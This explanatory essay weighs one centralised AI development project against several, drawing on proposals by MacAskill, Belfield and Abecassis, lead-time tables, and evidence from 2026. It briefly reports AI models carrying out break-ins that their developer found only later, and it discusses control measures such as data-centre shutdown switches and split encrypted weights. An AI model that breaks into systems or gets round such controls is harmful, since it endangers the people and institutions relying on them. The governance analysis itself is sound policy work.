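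They reject the argument that governments should centralise AI development properly now because it will centralise anyway. Rising training costs reduce the number of developers, but a second company can still enter if revenues are more than double the cost of training. Governments can also get closely involved through contracts and partnerships without merging developers. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

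### Whether one failure outweighs one success

Critics of the analysis argued that it missed a danger that exists even without racing. They compared each project that builds a very powerful AI to a draw from an urn of safe and unsafe systems. More projects mean more draws, and one unsafe system could be enough for catastrophe if attacking humanity is easier than defending it. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this danger doesn't depend on the projects disagreeing about anything.

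A defender of having several projects replied that one laboratory's safety findings might protect everyone. A laboratory that learned how to make powerful AI safe could share the method, or show convincingly that standard training produces dangerous systems. Its rivals could then no longer claim that safety was impossible or unnecessary.

The disagreement is about how the results combine. Suppose each project has an independent 40% chance of building its AI safely:

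| What a good outcome requires | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| At least one project succeeds | 40% | 92% |
| Every project succeeds | 40% | 1% |

The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes and may change as AI improves. The same defender thought that one success would matter more for the next few years, but that one failure might matter more once AI could design weapons capable of ending civilisation.

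The urn argument is stronger for biology than for hacking. A patch written with one company's model also stops attackers who use any other model to exploit the same flaw. But if one released model had already helped someone start an epidemic, a vaccine would probably come too late.

A single project may also take repeated risks, since it will train one model after another. Its advantage is that it can stop to investigate a warning sign without falling behind a domestic rival.

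### Whether centralising would slow progress

Other critics thought the most important effect of a single project would be a large slowdown. One cited nuclear fusion, where many groups worked on different designs in the 1960s. Supporters of a single approach, the ever-larger tokamak (a ring-shaped reactor), then won most of the government funding, and progress became very slow. Another reader replied that fusion may have been slow because it was hard, and that the recent boom in fusion came from better magnets and materials.

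The Manhattan Project, often cited as proof that centralising speeds up development, shows what a government can do by starting a field rather than by merging existing efforts. Almost nobody in the West was building an atomic bomb before it began, whereas frontier AI already has several well-funded companies.

A slowdown would give defenders more time before the next dangerous capability, provided foreign developers did not catch up. But the slowdown could come from incompetence, which would not make the project safer. One reader who had been considering a single project turned against the idea because they expected the US administration to put someone careless in charge. CAISI's rapid turnover of directors in 2026 gives this worry some support.

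### Three proposals that involve several countries

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Will MacAskill sets out a detailed design based on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts because a large lead would let the project slow down at crucial points.

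Belfield's partnership is the last of four proposed institutions. Under the first, national regulators would approve large training runs in advance and could block a model's release. The second, an international agency, would monitor compliance with these rules, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. The third would be an agreement to deny advanced chips to countries that did not comply. The partnership would then absorb private projects without banning them, because chipmakers would sell their newest chips to it first and perhaps exclusively.

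*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, addresses countries that have AI talent and computing power but cannot afford a frontier programme alone. Unless they pool their resources, these countries have to choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind, because the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%.

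| | MacAskill | Belfield's partnership | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, with others invited later | The US, democratic allies and leading companies | Mid-sized AI powers, without the US or China |
| Voting | By share of investment, with 52% for the US | The US decides and consults the others | No fixed rule |
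| A newly found dangerous capability | Deployment or release of weights needs a two-thirds vote | Tests throughout training, and regulators may block release | No set procedure |
| Frontier developers | One among the members | Fewer, perhaps one | Possibly one more worldwide |

In MacAskill's design, a dangerous model stays contained unless two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members agree to release it. The draft treaty attached to the design leaves out the condition about founding members, which could let the United States authorise a release alone. Companies may buy up to 23% of the shares but get no votes. If they bought the full 23% and those shares were left out of the vote count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over the two-thirds needed.

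The design also includes protections against the holder. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, so that no single government could take the model for itself.

The project would be less suited to fast defence, because giving a model to hospitals or software makers might count as deployment and require the same two-thirds vote. It would be better for the project to agree in advance that defenders get warnings and early access without a vote. Members would also need approval only for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, about 300 times what DeepSeek's V3 used, so a smaller model with a dangerous skill could fall outside the rule.

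Belfield uses his own judgement to rank private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second on security, behind the national project, and last on feasibility. Allies could raise objections or leave, but they would have no vote on what to do with a dangerous model.

Abecassis and colleagues let the founders decide whether to license their models, run them centrally, publish the weights or combine these options. They note that members with different interests would find it harder to withhold a model from everyone. This helps countries that fear losing access, which is a reasonable fear after the US order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of Mythos 5. It also makes containment harder, because any member could press for release.

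MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, while Hadshar and Davidson lean against a single Western one. The two positions are compatible if other governments could restrain the United States. But MacAskill's design gives the United States a majority of votes on ordinary decisions and places half of the computing power on its territory, so other governments' ability to restrain it depends largely on whether the switches and split weights would work in a crisis.

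### What happens to the window and the holder

A national merger removes domestic rivals but leaves foreign ones, which might speed up in response. Take a holder with three domestic rivals that are each 12 months away on average, plus one foreign rival. With the constant-hazard assumption used earlier, the average window in months would be:

| Distance of the foreign rival | Separate laboratories | Merged, foreign rival unchanged | Merged, foreign rival twice as fast |
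|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The merger makes the window much longer if the foreign rival is far behind. If the rival is close, the merger adds little time and may even shorten the window. In 2026, Moonshot was only months behind US developers on UK AISI's simulated network attack, so for that skill the United States was closer to the second case.

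If Moonshot did use distillation to learn from the answers of Anthropic's public models, a single project that sold less access would have given Moonshot less to copy, but it would also have given defenders less access.

The holder of a dangerous capability poses a greater danger in a national project, because the holder and its overseer belong to the same government. When Anthropic or OpenAI finds a dangerous capability, officials can test the company's claims, and the company can publicly dispute what officials say. In a national project, officials who want to keep a software flaw secret so they can use it for spying might also control the model that found it, the tests and the decision to warn anyone. The government could classify the records of an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, and outside investigators might never see them.

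A single project gives an inspector fewer places to look. To benefit from that, the government would need an inspector who does not answer to the project's leadership and is preferably outside the executive branch. In an international project, other members' governments can do the inspecting, and Belfield suggests that his proposed international agency could oversee the partnership.

### What evidence would favour one or several

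Repeated theft from companies that already had government help with security would be strong evidence for a single project. The failure of binding rules would be too, for example if one company kept releasing dangerous models while the others complied. A merger would also lengthen the window by much more if Chinese developers fell years behind and their government did not pool its resources.

The case for several projects would be stronger if outside auditors got full access and all the companies acted on their findings, or if Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier. Evidence that one laboratory's work often protects people from another's mistakes would also strengthen it.

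The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Leading companies weakened their earlier promises to pause development, as critics of competition would expect. But Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records, and a single project would have had no rival whose failure could warn it.

A merger looks like a poor choice for hacking on this evidence, since a foreign rival was close and defenders gained from having more than one supplier. It could make sense for biology if a single release might kill millions and no defence could be ready in time.

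One reason to wait is that a government can merge companies later, but may be unable to break up a project that has become more powerful than the institutions meant to control it. MacAskill warns that waiting is also risky, because the largest training run may cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and governments may then be unwilling to pay for a bigger one. Belfield's plan starts with a pilot, in which the partners would build one data centre and train one model under very strict security. The companies could carry on during the pilot, and governments would learn whether such a project can keep its weights safe, work quickly and accept inspection.
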